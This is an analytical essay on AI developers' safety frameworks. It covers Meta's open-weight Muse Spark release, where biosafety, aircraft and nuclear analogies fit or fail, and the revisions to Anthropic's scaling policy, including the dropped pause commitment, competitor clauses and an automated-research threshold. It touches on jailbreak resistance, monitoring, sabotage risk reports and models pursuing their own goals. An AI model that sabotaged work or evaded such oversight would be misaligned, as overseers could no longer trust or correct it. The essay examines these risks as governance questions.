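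Meta showed restraint in delaying the launch, but the delay is weak evidence of how it would handle catastrophic risk. The product was Meta's personal agent, which connects to services such as Gmail and PayPal. Asianet Newsable's *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg Admits AI Moved Faster Than Metaverse Vision* reports that Zuckerberg told an interviewer he had wanted to get the privacy and security right and that waiting had made it "a better product for people". Meta did not need a threshold in its framework to stop the launch, because any sensible company would hesitate to release an agent that might mishandle its customers' money.

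Zuckerberg argued more broadly that people will not use agents that are "misaligned with them and that don't do what they ask" (full text in ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా*, 2026). That incentive protects customers but does little for the victims of misuse, since someone planning an attack also wants a model that does what they ask. Legal liability, the other incentive Zuckerberg cited, covers victims better, but it depends on a court tracing the harm to Meta. That would be harder if someone outside Meta had retrained the model and run it privately.

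### The weights that Meta published and the model it kept

Meta released the weights as Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026, as it had promised in August. The model can run on two Apple desktop computers, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*, so users need no further contact with Meta or any cloud company.

Meta released a version of Spark 1.2 with additional safety training. According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance with its new Muse Spark* (2026), Meta added the training because people can modify open models and run them independently, and Meta said the model had passed release criteria based on its framework. Extra training is an odd answer to that worry, since users who can modify a model can also remove the training. The more relevant evidence would be how dangerous the model became after Meta's staff had tried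 to retrain it. Mint doesn't report by how much the model passed.

Meta can reasonably point to competing models. Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) reports that in one coding test from Meta's own results, Spark Open scored 76.4 and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, scored 85. Kimi K3's weights are also public, so the comparison does not treat a closed model as equivalent to one people can download. But a coding score is weak evidence about biological weapons risk. At most, it suggests that the release added little to what programmers, including malicious ones, could already download.

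Muse Wonder, the stronger model that Meta launched the same month, is still closed. Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) reports that Meta could not rule out that Wonder would reach the High level for chemical and biological misuse without safeguards, but judged the remaining risk moderate or lower with them. Filters on Meta's servers can provide part of that protection. If Meta published the weights, the safeguards would have to keep working after the model was retrained, so Wonder could meet the April rules as a closed model but not as an open one.

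Meta has not said that risk was why it published one model's weights and withheld another's. If it was, this would be the best example so far of a framework and open release working together. *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) gives no reason for keeping the weights closed. It refers to a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", the name Meta also used for the rules behind Spark Open, and says a full safety report will come "soon". In April, Meta had promised to publish such reports "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", a phrase loose enough to allow a launch before the report.

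## Biosafety levels, aircraft and other comparisons used to explain the frameworks

Developers often explain their frameworks by comparing them to safety rules in older industries. These comparisons save a lot of explanation, but they also make a company's recent document look like an established practice and suggest who should enforce it. Readers will probably picture a careful laboratory if AI models are compared to dangerous microbes, and a government inspector if they are compared to aircraft.

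*AI is Like…* (2023), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, collects more than fifty analogies for AI and reviews the policies each tends to favour. Maas warned that adopting an analogy without examining it can lead to the wrong rules. Here, the analogy behind Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) most needs examining. Amodei said in 2023 that the system was "loosely modeled after" the internationally recognized biosafety levels for handling biological materials.

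### Four kinds of laboratory and four kinds of model

A biosafety level (BSL) is a set of precautions for a laboratory. CDC, the main American public health agency, describes four levels, each adding controls to the one below. The table pairs these levels with the ASLs as Amodei described them in 2023. Some of the laboratory details come from ASPR's *Biosafety Levels*, a guide from another part of the US health department.

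| Level | Organisms in the laboratory | Typical precautions | AI model at the ASL with the same number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not known to consistently cause disease in healthy adults, such as harmless *E. coli* | Basic good practice and surfaces that are easy to clean | Little or no risk, such as a program that only plays chess |
| 2 | Moderate hazard, such as *Staphylococcus aureus* | Self-closing doors that lock, eyewash stations, equipment to decontaminate waste | A wide range of present-day risks, but no truly dangerous abilities |
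| 3 | Serious or lethal disease that spreads through the air, such as tuberculosis | Experiments inside safety cabinets, and air that flows into the laboratory and not out of it | Practical help with catastrophic misuse of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| 4 | Frequently fatal infections without a vaccine or treatment, such as Ebola | Sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air, in an isolated zone | Near-human autonomy, or the world's main source of a serious global security threat |

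Amodei placed the models of 2023 at ASL-2. This rating could mislead a listener who knew the laboratory levels, because nobody had measured how far apart the AI levels were. It did not establish that Claude was about as dangerous as a common skin bacterium and two clearly defined levels below Ebola.

### Who decides how to contain an organism

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's biomedical research, has had rules for work on engineered genetic material for nearly fifty years (NIH, 2025). The current rules sort organisms into four risk groups by how ill they make healthy adults and whether doctors can prevent or treat the disease (NIH, 2024). These groups are separate from biosafety levels, which describe the laboratory.

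The risk group and the laboratory level often have the same number, but they don't have to. The dengue viruses are in Risk Group 2, and scientists may grow them in a level 2 laboratory, but NIH recommends stricter containment for infecting animals with them. The scientist in charge makes the first assessment, starting from the risk group and then considering the planned experiment. For riskier work, the institution's own biosafety committee, which must include at least two outsiders, has to approve the assessment and the level. A few kinds of experiment also need approval from NIH. NIH admits that assessing risk is "ultimately a subjective process".

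Much of this system is guidance. The standard American manual, which CDC and NIH first published in 1984, defines the four levels. The foreword to its sixth edition, CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, says that the editors intended it as advice and not as regulation, although they know that some people use it as regulation.

The NIH rules have more force. An institution that takes NIH money for research on engineered genetic material must follow them in all such research, including projects NIH doesn't fund. If it doesn't, NIH can suspend or end the institution's funding, or require it to get approval before each project. In August 2026 NIH proposed a replacement policy. CITI Program, a research training provider, reports that the new policy would extend NIH's oversight to other biological hazards. The European Union defines the levels in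 a directive, according to LIMSWiki's *Biosafety level*.

Government agencies define the biosafety levels and classify the organisms, whereas Anthropic sets its own rules, and critics of the ASLs can object to the analogy for that reason. But the people who apply the biosafety rules mostly work for the institution that wants to do the research. CDC's *Laboratory Biosafety Level Criteria*, from an older edition of the manual, even let a laboratory director decide alone to do some routine level 3 work in a suitably ventilated level 2 laboratory. Self-assessment is therefore a normal part of biosafety, and Anthropic's use of it does not make the analogy a bad one.

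A university that assesses its own lab cannot redefine biosafety level 3 because its new building falls short, and it can lose its grants if it ignores the NIH rules. In 2023 Anthropic wrote the definitions of its own safety levels, decided which one each model met, and could amend them. Its policy was a formal directive of its board, which was accountable to the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, but no outside body could penalise the company for a bad assessment as NIH can penalise a university.

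### Where a model differs from a microbe

A scientist who orders a sample of tuberculosis bacteria already knows roughly what they can do and can prepare the laboratory before they arrive. But an AI developer has to train a model before it can test what the model can do, and even then it may not find out. In early 2025 Amodei said that nobody truly knows a model's capabilities until a million people have access to it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations transcript *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*.

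Engineered organisms make this contrast less sharp. NIH warns that genetic sequences from several sources may combine into something more dangerous than any of those sources. It advises scientists to assume that each sequence will work as it did in its original host, and says it may be prudent to start from the highest risk group among the sources. FSU's *BSL-4*, a university safety document, applies similar caution to natural organisms, advising that close relatives of level 4 agents be handled at level 4 until there is enough data to justify a lower level.

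Anthropic followed this principle when it gave Claude Opus 4 the ASL-3 safeguards without proof that the model needed them. But it decided this when it was about to release a finished model. To follow laboratory practice more closely, Anthropic would choose the security for a training run based on the most dangerous model the run might plausibly produce.

Anthropic's original policy contained something similar, a sixfold buffer between its current models and the next threshold. The company dropped that fixed number in October 2024 because it thought the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. That may be true, but biologists who are similarly uncertain choose the stricter laboratory.

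#### Accidents and attacks

Biosafety levels mainly protect laboratory workers and their neighbours from accidents, whereas ASL-3 mainly guards against people who want to cause harm by misusing or stealing the model. Biologists call protection against such people biosecurity and treat it as a separate discipline. An introduction to the fifth edition of the manual *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* notes that federal regulations had begun to require more security against the theft, loss or misuse of dangerous organisms.

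Anthropic named its levels after biosafety levels, which are largely advisory, although the dangers it had in mind are closer to those covered by compulsory US government rules. The biological comparison is therefore a decent argument for legally binding security at AI companies, but a much weaker one for leaving security to a voluntary policy.

The biosafety analogy is weakest for released models. A level 4 laboratory keeps Ebola away from the public, whereas Anthropic wants millions of people to use an ASL-3 model for almost everything except a narrow range of dangerous tasks. The success of biological containment is therefore very little evidence that filters can block those tasks in a widely used model. The relevant evidence is how well the filters resist jailbreaks, and it has to come from AI companies and the people who attack their models.

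### How Anthropic took its levels apart

An architect can look up the requirements for a biosafety level 4 laboratory, but in 2023 there were no comparable requirements for ASL-4. Amodei roughly described the models that would trigger it and thought that Anthropic would probably need to understand what happens inside a model in enough detail to make an "affirmative case" that it was safe. The rest would be worked out later. The scheme looked complete from the start, but its top level was mostly a plan to do more research.

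Anthropic then changed the scheme in three steps, which it records in the change log of version 3.0. In October 2024 it redefined an ASL as a group of safeguards. Until then the term had also referred to models, so a single number described both how dangerous a model was and how well it was protected. Biologists avoid this by using risk groups for the danger and biosafety levels for the protection, and Anthropic now had a similar pair in its capability thresholds and its ASLs. This was an improvement, but the confusion persisted in conversation. In early 2025 Amodei was still describing biosafety levels as a measure of how dangerous pathogens are.

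In March 2025, two months before it first used ASL-3, Anthropic formally dropped its promise to define each level by the time it reached the previous one. It explained that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model might be very good at biology but poor at acting on its own, and so have no obvious place on a single scale. Anthropic promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Its reasoning is sound, but in giving it Anthropic also admitted that the laboratory levels were a poor template.

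Version 3.0, in February 2026, completed the move away from the levels by replacing them, for future models, with four capability thresholds. Anthropic still uses the ASL names for protections it already has. For each threshold, it describes the argument a developer should be able to make. If a model could significantly help expert teams build new biological weapons, for example, the developer should argue convincingly that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak it reliably or do catastrophic harm with stolen weights. Anthropic suggests what this would probably take but does not list required controls. These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to meet them unilaterally.

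Anthropic says it found specific lists of controls "overly rigid" for future models. Amodei made the point more bluntly in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that a company that fixes its requirements in advance is very likely to spend 95% of its compliance effort on things that turn out to matter very little, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. He gives no data for the figure, so it is best read as a complaint from experience.

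Oddly, abandoning the levels brought Anthropic closer to how biosafety works. CDC describes the core principle of its manual as risk assessment for each protocol, because no single document can identify every combination of risks and precautions. A biosafety committee spends its time on arguments about particular experiments too. But it also has four fixed sets of precautions to choose from, and someone other than the scientist has to accept the argument. Anthropic has no fixed sets for its future models, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether its own risk assessment is adequate. (The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case depends heavily on the risks that competitors pose anyway.)

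Safety arguments are harder for outsiders to check than the lists of controls they replaced. Outsiders could compare a list with what the company did, but two competent people can read the same safety argument and disagree about whether it is strong. Anthropic concedes this and writes that the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make such arguments and which arguments are good enough.

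### Cars, aircraft and drugs

In the same 2023 speech, Amodei used the example of a car with a surprise rocket booster to show how AI differs from most industries. The example is a good argument for frequent testing, but it also undermines his comparison with biosafety, since bacteria stored in a freezer do not usually develop unexpected abilities.

By June 2026 Amodei was writing that the best analogy for AI at its current stage was to "cars, airplanes, or drugs", which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. He wanted AI rules modelled on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, and he wanted regulators to have the power to block or reverse a release.

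The three industries are regulated differently. In the United States, carmakers certify their own cars as meeting federal standards, and the government can order a recall afterwards, but a new type of airliner or a new drug needs approval before it goes on sale. Someone who likens AI to cars could therefore mean something fairly close to the present arrangement with better standards, while someone who likens it to aircraft is asking for licensing. Amodei clearly means the stricter version, since he chose the FAA as his comparison.

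The comparison with drugs also raises the problem of time. Later in the essay Amodei complains that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European system, and he wants faster approval for medicines that AI helps to discover. He explicitly distinguishes the uses of AI, where he worries more that regulation will be too slow, from AI itself, where he worries more that it will be too weak, so his position is consistent. But developers now replace their best models within months, so a regulator doing the FAA's job for AI models would have to work faster than aviation or drug regulators have had to.

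Engineers can test an aircraft against the conditions in which it will fly. Amodei told an audience in 2025 that nobody can formally verify a model as they can some computer code, and that no amount of testing before release makes its abilities certain. If he is right, an agency that licenses models after testing them will sometimes approve a dangerous one, so the power to reverse a release is at least as important as the power to block it. That power would not help with a model whose weights are already public, such as Meta's Muse Spark Open.

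### Nuclear inspectors and nuclear materials

In May 2023, seven months before OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for AI systems far beyond those of the day. This international body would inspect the most powerful projects, require audits and restrict what they could deploy.

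The proposal left OpenAI's existing products alone. The three wanted companies to be free to develop models below a high capability threshold without this kind of regulation. The IAEA also has less power than many people assume. Its inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, while national regulators license the reactors. The inspectors can do this partly because they can weigh and seal uranium, unlike a model file, which anyone with access can copy. OpenAI's leaders saw the need for something measurable and suggested tracking computing power and energy use.

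Amodei similarly uses nuclear technology to describe a later stage. In his 2026 essay he wrote that the most powerful systems might soon look less like aircraft and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", threatening humanity and not only public safety. He said governments might then need more aggressive measures than the ones he was proposing, but he did not want to go further than the evidence supported. He gave no test for when that stage had arrived. ASL-4 had the same weakness in 2023, when its purpose was roughly clear but its exact requirements were not.

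### Safety cases without a regulator

Developers have copied the safety case method itself, rather than only using it as a comparison. In Britain, for example, the operator of a nuclear site must write a structured argument that its plant is safe. The operator does most of the work because it knows the plant best, and an independent regulator's job is to assess the argument sceptically.

Safety cases gradually replaced biosafety as the model for Anthropic's policy. Amodei's "affirmative case" for ASL-4 was an early sign of this change. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require a positive argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. It said safety cases had inspired the new requirement. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have since taken up safety cases too.

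Developers have adopted the safety case without the regulator, and a company that accepts a safety case it wrote itself is using only half of the method. Even the full method can fail when everyone involved expects a reassuring answer. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all fourteen people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people responsible for the case assumed that the aircraft's long record meant it was safe. An AI developer that has released many models without a catastrophe could easily make the same assumption.

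### From containment to licensing

In 2023 Anthropic compared its framework to a laboratory in which the operator contains the hazard, but by 2026 its chief executive, Amodei, was describing an agency that can ground aircraft. He explains the change by writing that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so a detailed law would probably have missed the important ones. He now considers the risks clear, especially in cybersecurity. This explanation is reasonable and fits his 2023 statement that he wanted governments to build testing and auditing regimes eventually.

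The pattern does not hold for the whole industry, since OpenAI was already talking about international inspectors in May 2023. That year, OpenAI and Anthropic both expected to manage their current models under their own rules and left outside enforcement for later. OpenAI reserved it for superintelligence, and Anthropic for whenever governments were ready to build on its prototype. Amodei's aircraft comparison is stronger than either proposal because he uses it to ask for an enforcer now, for models that his own company already sells.

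## Whether a framework must stay free to change

Amodei now wants a regulator that could block or reverse a release. Until one exists, developers can rewrite the rules they apply to themselves, and all four have done so. Their defence of this freedom runs roughly as follows:

1. AI models, and the methods for testing and protecting them, change faster than anyone can write good rules for them.
2. A promise made early may therefore demand the wrong thing by the time it applies.
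3. A developer that keeps such a promise wastes effort or does harm, while one that revises it can do something better.
4. Developers should therefore be free to revise their frameworks.

Decent evidence supports the first two steps. Anthropic's first policy, for example, called for stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and keep running without human help. A year later, the company had decided that this ability, at the level originally considered, did not need ASL-3 protections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains in its change log that the company had chosen the threshold partly to have something in place while it worked out what the threats were.

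The last step does not quite follow, because a company that can revise a bad promise can also revise a good one that has become expensive. The argument therefore also needs the premise that developers will mostly use this freedom well. It also does not show that the developer should decide alone, since an outside body could approve the changes.

### Karnofsky's case against rigid promises

Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, regards a rigid promise as a bet on the future. He argues that it makes the wrong decision harder to take later if the developer has guessed right, but gets in the way of the right decision if the developer has guessed wrong.

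He thinks the damage from a wrong guess is easy to underestimate. The people who care most about safety usually do most of the work a framework creates, so a badly chosen requirement takes them away from more urgent problems. Staff who find a rule unreasonable tend to satisfy its wording and forget its purpose. If a rule burdens the business heavily and makes the models only slightly safer, colleagues may also turn against the framework and safety work in general.

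Karnofsky's main example is ASL-4. People at Anthropic generally understood it to mean protecting model weights against state-backed attackers, and the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would need such protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build it in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the company to a similar degree. Staff could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make small improvements and hope the deadline moved. He concluded that a target works best when it is ambitious but achievable.

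This argument is convincing for ASL-4 but weaker against binding promises in general, because a company can also bind itself to something it can achieve without predicting the science. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have guaranteed minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability.

Critics argue that a company's promise to install a safeguard adds little if the company would install it anyway. They say the promise matters when keeping it means losing money or a lead over a rival, which is also when the company has most reason to decide that the promise is out of date. If the company can cancel the promise at that point, outsiders have something closer to a forecast of its behavior than a commitment.

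Karnofsky replies that cancelling is not so easy. He began pushing for the new policy in February 2025, and it took a year. He wants it to be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, but not hard to change every policy. But most of that difficulty was inside the company. Three months into his effort, Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, so outsiders were relying on a promise that the person leading its revision wanted to drop.

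### What the companies changed

The table lists the main revisions since October 2024, with the reasons the developers gave. "Looser" means a developer promised less than before, whether or not the change was sensible.

| Date | Change | Direction | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | RSP 2.0: six months between full rounds of tests instead of three, after a three-day overrun | Looser | Short intervals favoured frequent tests over thorough ones |
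| March 2025 | RSP 2.1: new capability thresholds, but no more promise to define each safety level in advance | Mixed | Capabilities do not fall into neat levels |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's version 2: persuasion no longer a tracked risk | Looser | OpenAI would handle it through usage rules and investigations of misuse |
| 14 May 2025 | RSP 2.2: ASL-3 security no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Looser | Few employees could steal a model, and the main danger comes from large numbers of users |
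| 24 February 2026 | RSP 3.0: public goals and regular risk reports in place of the pause commitment | Looser on stopping, tighter on reporting | Risk depends on every developer, and a lone pause could make things worse |
| 2 April 2026 | RSP 3.1: clearer threshold for automated research, and a statement that Anthropic may still pause | Neutral | Readers had found two passages unclear |
| 7 April 2026 | Meta's new framework: loss of control added | Mostly tighter | More advanced models need tests of greater autonomy |
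| April 2026 | FSF 3.1: new thresholds below the critical ones | Mostly tighter | To cover harm that is significant but not severe |
| 29 April 2026 | RSP 3.2: Anthropic's trust may request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Tighter | None in the change log |
| 26 May 2026 | RSP 3.3: new definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Unclear | To follow the threat more closely |
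| 8 July 2026 | RSP 3.4: narrower threshold for automated research; fewer staff guaranteed the full risk report; public notice of redactions | Mixed | The threshold was hard to define, and some information was too sensitive to share widely |
| August to November 2026 | OpenAI: more monitoring, and a safety review before each stage of a model's life, without a new framework | Tighter | More capable models and the Hugging Face breach |

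The companies have mostly tightened what they monitor and report, and weakened their commitments to stop work. The revisions differ too much in importance for a count of "looser" and "tighter" changes to mean much. Besides Anthropic's change, Google DeepMind gradually dropped its 2024 promise to put work on hold. OpenAI is the exception, because it kept its duty to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

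#### Three changes that look convenient

Anthropic lengthened its testing interval by three months just after missing a deadline by three days. The timing looks bad, and the overrun alone does not justify the change. But the same review had found that some tests lacked basic techniques, which more time could plausibly fix. Anthropic also kept a second trigger, a fourfold increase in effective compute, so a sudden jump in scale would still bring the next tests forward.

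The change to insider security is harder to judge. Anthropic made it eight days before activating ASL-3. It said the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than a theft to give them one. This is reasonable but incomplete, because an employee who stole the weights could also publish them, and then everyone would have an unguarded model. Karnofsky later gave a different reason, that protecting the weights from sophisticated technical staff would have been unrealistic in the time available. Both reasons may be true, but the change log includes only the one about the threat.

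OpenAI's decision to remove persuasion as a tracked category follows from its own criteria. It tracks only harms that are immediate or impossible to remedy, and harm from a persuasive model would often build up gradually, leaving time to respond. However, OpenAI introduced those criteria in the same revision that removed the category, so they do not independently support the decision.

#### A threshold that disappeared as models approached it

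A less noticeable part of version 3.0 is more troubling. Under version 2.2, a model would have crossed Anthropic's first threshold for automated research if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have had to explain how it had reduced the risk from models pursuing their own goals.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic stated that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it dropped the threshold and kept only a higher one, for AI that could compress two years of progress into one.

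Anthropic had already found a decent way around the problem. It had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, without first settling whether the model had crossed the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6. So it gave up a duty but continued much of the work. This is better than giving up both, but the timing is what one would expect if Anthropic were avoiding a threshold, though it may have had other motives.

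### The end of the pause commitment

Anthropic's older promise always had exceptions. Its first policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Williams and Freund found a much wider exception in version 2.0, available if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Both exceptions were easy to miss, and the second was in a footnote. Many readers thought Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and Williams and Freund fault the company for not correcting them.

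Anthropic dropped the promise because of a collective action problem, in which each company's best choice depends on what the others do. If one developer stops to build safeguards and the rest carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The one that stopped may also lose the ability to do useful safety research, which often requires access to the most advanced models. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

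Williams and Freund compare three options. Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception when the time came, or drop it openly and add reporting. They prefer the third because relying on the exception would tempt Anthropic to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it was not. Karnofsky adds that a change at the last possible moment would have sent rivals a worse signal.

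They still have serious criticisms. Without the promise, they think, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would attract public scrutiny and possibly regulators, while publishing a risk report that discloses high risk and justifies going ahead would attract much less attention. A real pause might also persuade governments that the danger was serious. Karnofsky doubts this. In the political climate of early 2026, he expected that pausing alone would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and recruit.

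Neither side has much evidence, because no leading developer has stopped for long. OpenAI halted training of its best models for eleven days in September 2026, and accepts that its stricter requirements slow its releases. This shows that a company can stop briefly on its own without an obvious disaster for its business, but it is little evidence about the pause of several years that Karnofsky feared.

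#### Free to pause, but not obliged to

Five weeks after version 3.0, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, and said this had always been true. The clarification corrects anyone who had read the new policy as a decision to proceed whatever the risk. But critics had objected that Anthropic no longer stated when it would have to pause, not that it lacked the freedom to do so, and version 3.1 does not restore such a statement.

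The policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the abandoned commitment in a list of complaints about Anthropic, which Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces. Amodei answered with a list of sacrifices the company had made, including its strict biology filters and its delay of the Mythos model. Mowshowitz agrees that the sacrifices were substantial, although he thinks other considerations forced several of them. The list is good evidence that Anthropic does not always choose revenue over safety. But the biology filters date from the period when its policy required them, so they are a poor example for anyone arguing that the company can manage without binding rules.

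In November, Amodei (2026) went a little further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that stopping AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable" but that developers needed to slow down enough to proceed safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This condition is much harder to meet than the one in the old promise, under which missing safeguards for a single model would have been enough.

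#### How the replacement goals have worked

Anthropic replaced the threat of a pause with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates. The company can change the goals, but says it will try not to weaken any of them simply because it cannot meet them. Karnofsky thought most of the old policy's force had come from everyone at the company knowing that a goal was public and had the leaders' support. He hoped the same pressure would work for the roadmap.

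Some early evidence supports this. In February, Anthropic set a goal of building, by January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match or beat all the participants in its bug bounty. It had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed this goal in October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run over nearly five months. It had completed two other goals by April.

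But these goals did not require Anthropic to give anything up. A company can be expected to look for better ways to find jailbreaks even without a threat, because finding them protects the products it sells. A conflict between a goal and a launch will be a better test of the roadmap.

### What each company may do if a rival goes ahead

Like Anthropic, some other developers make their promises depend on competitors. A competitor clause lets a developer relax or reconsider a safeguard if rivals go ahead without it. METR suggested the idea in 2023, when it introduced safety frameworks, so that careful companies would not fall behind careless ones. It attached the demanding condition that a company using the exception should tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was doing so, and that its own work was no longer safe.

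None of the four companies has adopted quite that condition, and their versions differ a good deal.

| Developer | What triggers the clause | What it must disclose | What stays in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, versions 2.0 to 2.2 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | The overall level of risk, including from its own models; it must also press the US government to regulate | No stated minimum |
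| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Stricter duties apply only if Anthropic has a clear lead or its rivals have strong safeguards | How rivals affected its decision, if industry-wide risk is high and it relies on the comparison | ASL-3 protections, risk reports and public goals |
| OpenAI, version 2 | OpenAI confirms that a rival has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | The change itself, and evidence that its safeguards are still stronger than the rival's | Safeguards stronger than the rival's, with no meaningful rise in overall risk |
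| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | Nothing specific | No stated minimum |
| Meta, April 2026 | No separate event; rivals' models can lower the measured risk | Its ordinary safety report | Whatever the resulting risk level requires |

OpenAI's clause is the strictest of these as written. OpenAI must establish that a rival has gone ahead before loosening its safeguards, so they stay in place if it is unsure. Google DeepMind's condition is looser. It wrote in 2025 that its adoption of the framework might depend on what others did, and under version 3.1 it can still accept weaker security if other developers protect similar models no better. Meta never has to announce any relaxation, because its risk assessment already includes the comparison with other developers.

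Until 2026, Anthropic made strong promises that it could later weaken. It now makes weaker promises that it will strengthen in certain conditions. If it has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model (one that crosses the threshold for automated research), and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it matches them.

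These conditions leave out the case that worries Anthropic most. If three companies have highly capable models and only two of them are careful, neither duty to delay applies, because Anthropic does not have a clear lead and not every competitor is safe. The duties also don't apply when Anthropic lacks clear or strong evidence, and it admits that it will often not have enough information about its rivals. Karnofsky defends this by arguing that a duty to pause whenever such evidence was missing could force the company to do something nobody thought wise. He makes only modest claims for the clause, which he regards as a signal of intentions.

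#### If every company has a clause

The objection that these clauses hold nobody back, because each developer may relax its safeguards when another does, is partly right, but it depends on the wording. If every developer keeps its safeguards, none of the clauses takes effect, and each developer has a reason not to be the first to relax them. Problems start when one developer has no such restraint, or when the others wrongly suspect that it has none.

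The outcome depends on whether the clause limits how far a company can lower its safeguards. If two companies both adopted OpenAI's wording, each would have to stay more protective than the rival it was responding to, so neither could use the other's response to justify going lower still. A third company with weaker safeguards might lead both to lower theirs, but they would have to stay above that company's level. Google DeepMind's wording has no comparable limit, so two companies using it could keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other. The objection is therefore fair for some clauses and much less so for OpenAI's, although OpenAI would still be the judge of whose safeguards were stronger.

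A better answer would be for every developer to face the same rule at the same time. In a proposal published in November 2026, Altman and Brockman called for shared limits, partly to keep careful companies from being at a commercial disadvantage. In effect, they conceded that a company's own framework cannot fully solve the problem.

### A threshold met under the new rules

In the same month, Anthropic's revised policy had its first serious test. The remaining threshold for automated research is a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes largely from AI doing the research. Anthropic had rewritten the threshold's definition twice since February. In July it made the threshold harder to reach by specifying that steady or slowing overall progress would not meet it, even if progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI.

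On 2 November, Anthropic warned in the papers for its stock market listing that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. It also disclosed that it had noticed such an acceleration before only after it had happened, and that it might rewrite the policy, according to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), a news digest. A version from a week earlier did not include the warning.

Three days later METR published an outside assessment, for which Anthropic had provided internal data and staff interviews. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold already seemed to have been crossed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk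 Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

On 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on its current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The statements are compatible because the declaration was about where the company's research is heading, while the earlier statement was about a single model.

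Anthropic admitted to meeting its most serious threshold on the basis of a forecast, nine days before its shares were due to begin trading. This supports Karnofsky's argument better than anything else in the record. He thought the old policy put pressure on the company's assessments because such an admission could have forced it to stop, and the new policy had removed that penalty. But other pressures also encouraged the admission. Companies face legal penalties for misleading investors, and METR had just made its doubts public.

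The admission was also easier to make because it committed Anthropic to less. Anthropic already had goals for this threshold, such as keeping and analysing logs of all its critical development work. It has to arrange a full outside review if a risk report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. But it has no general duty to pause, and the duty to delay applies only in the two situations above. So the new policy may well make Anthropic's assessments more honest but reduce their effect on what the company does.

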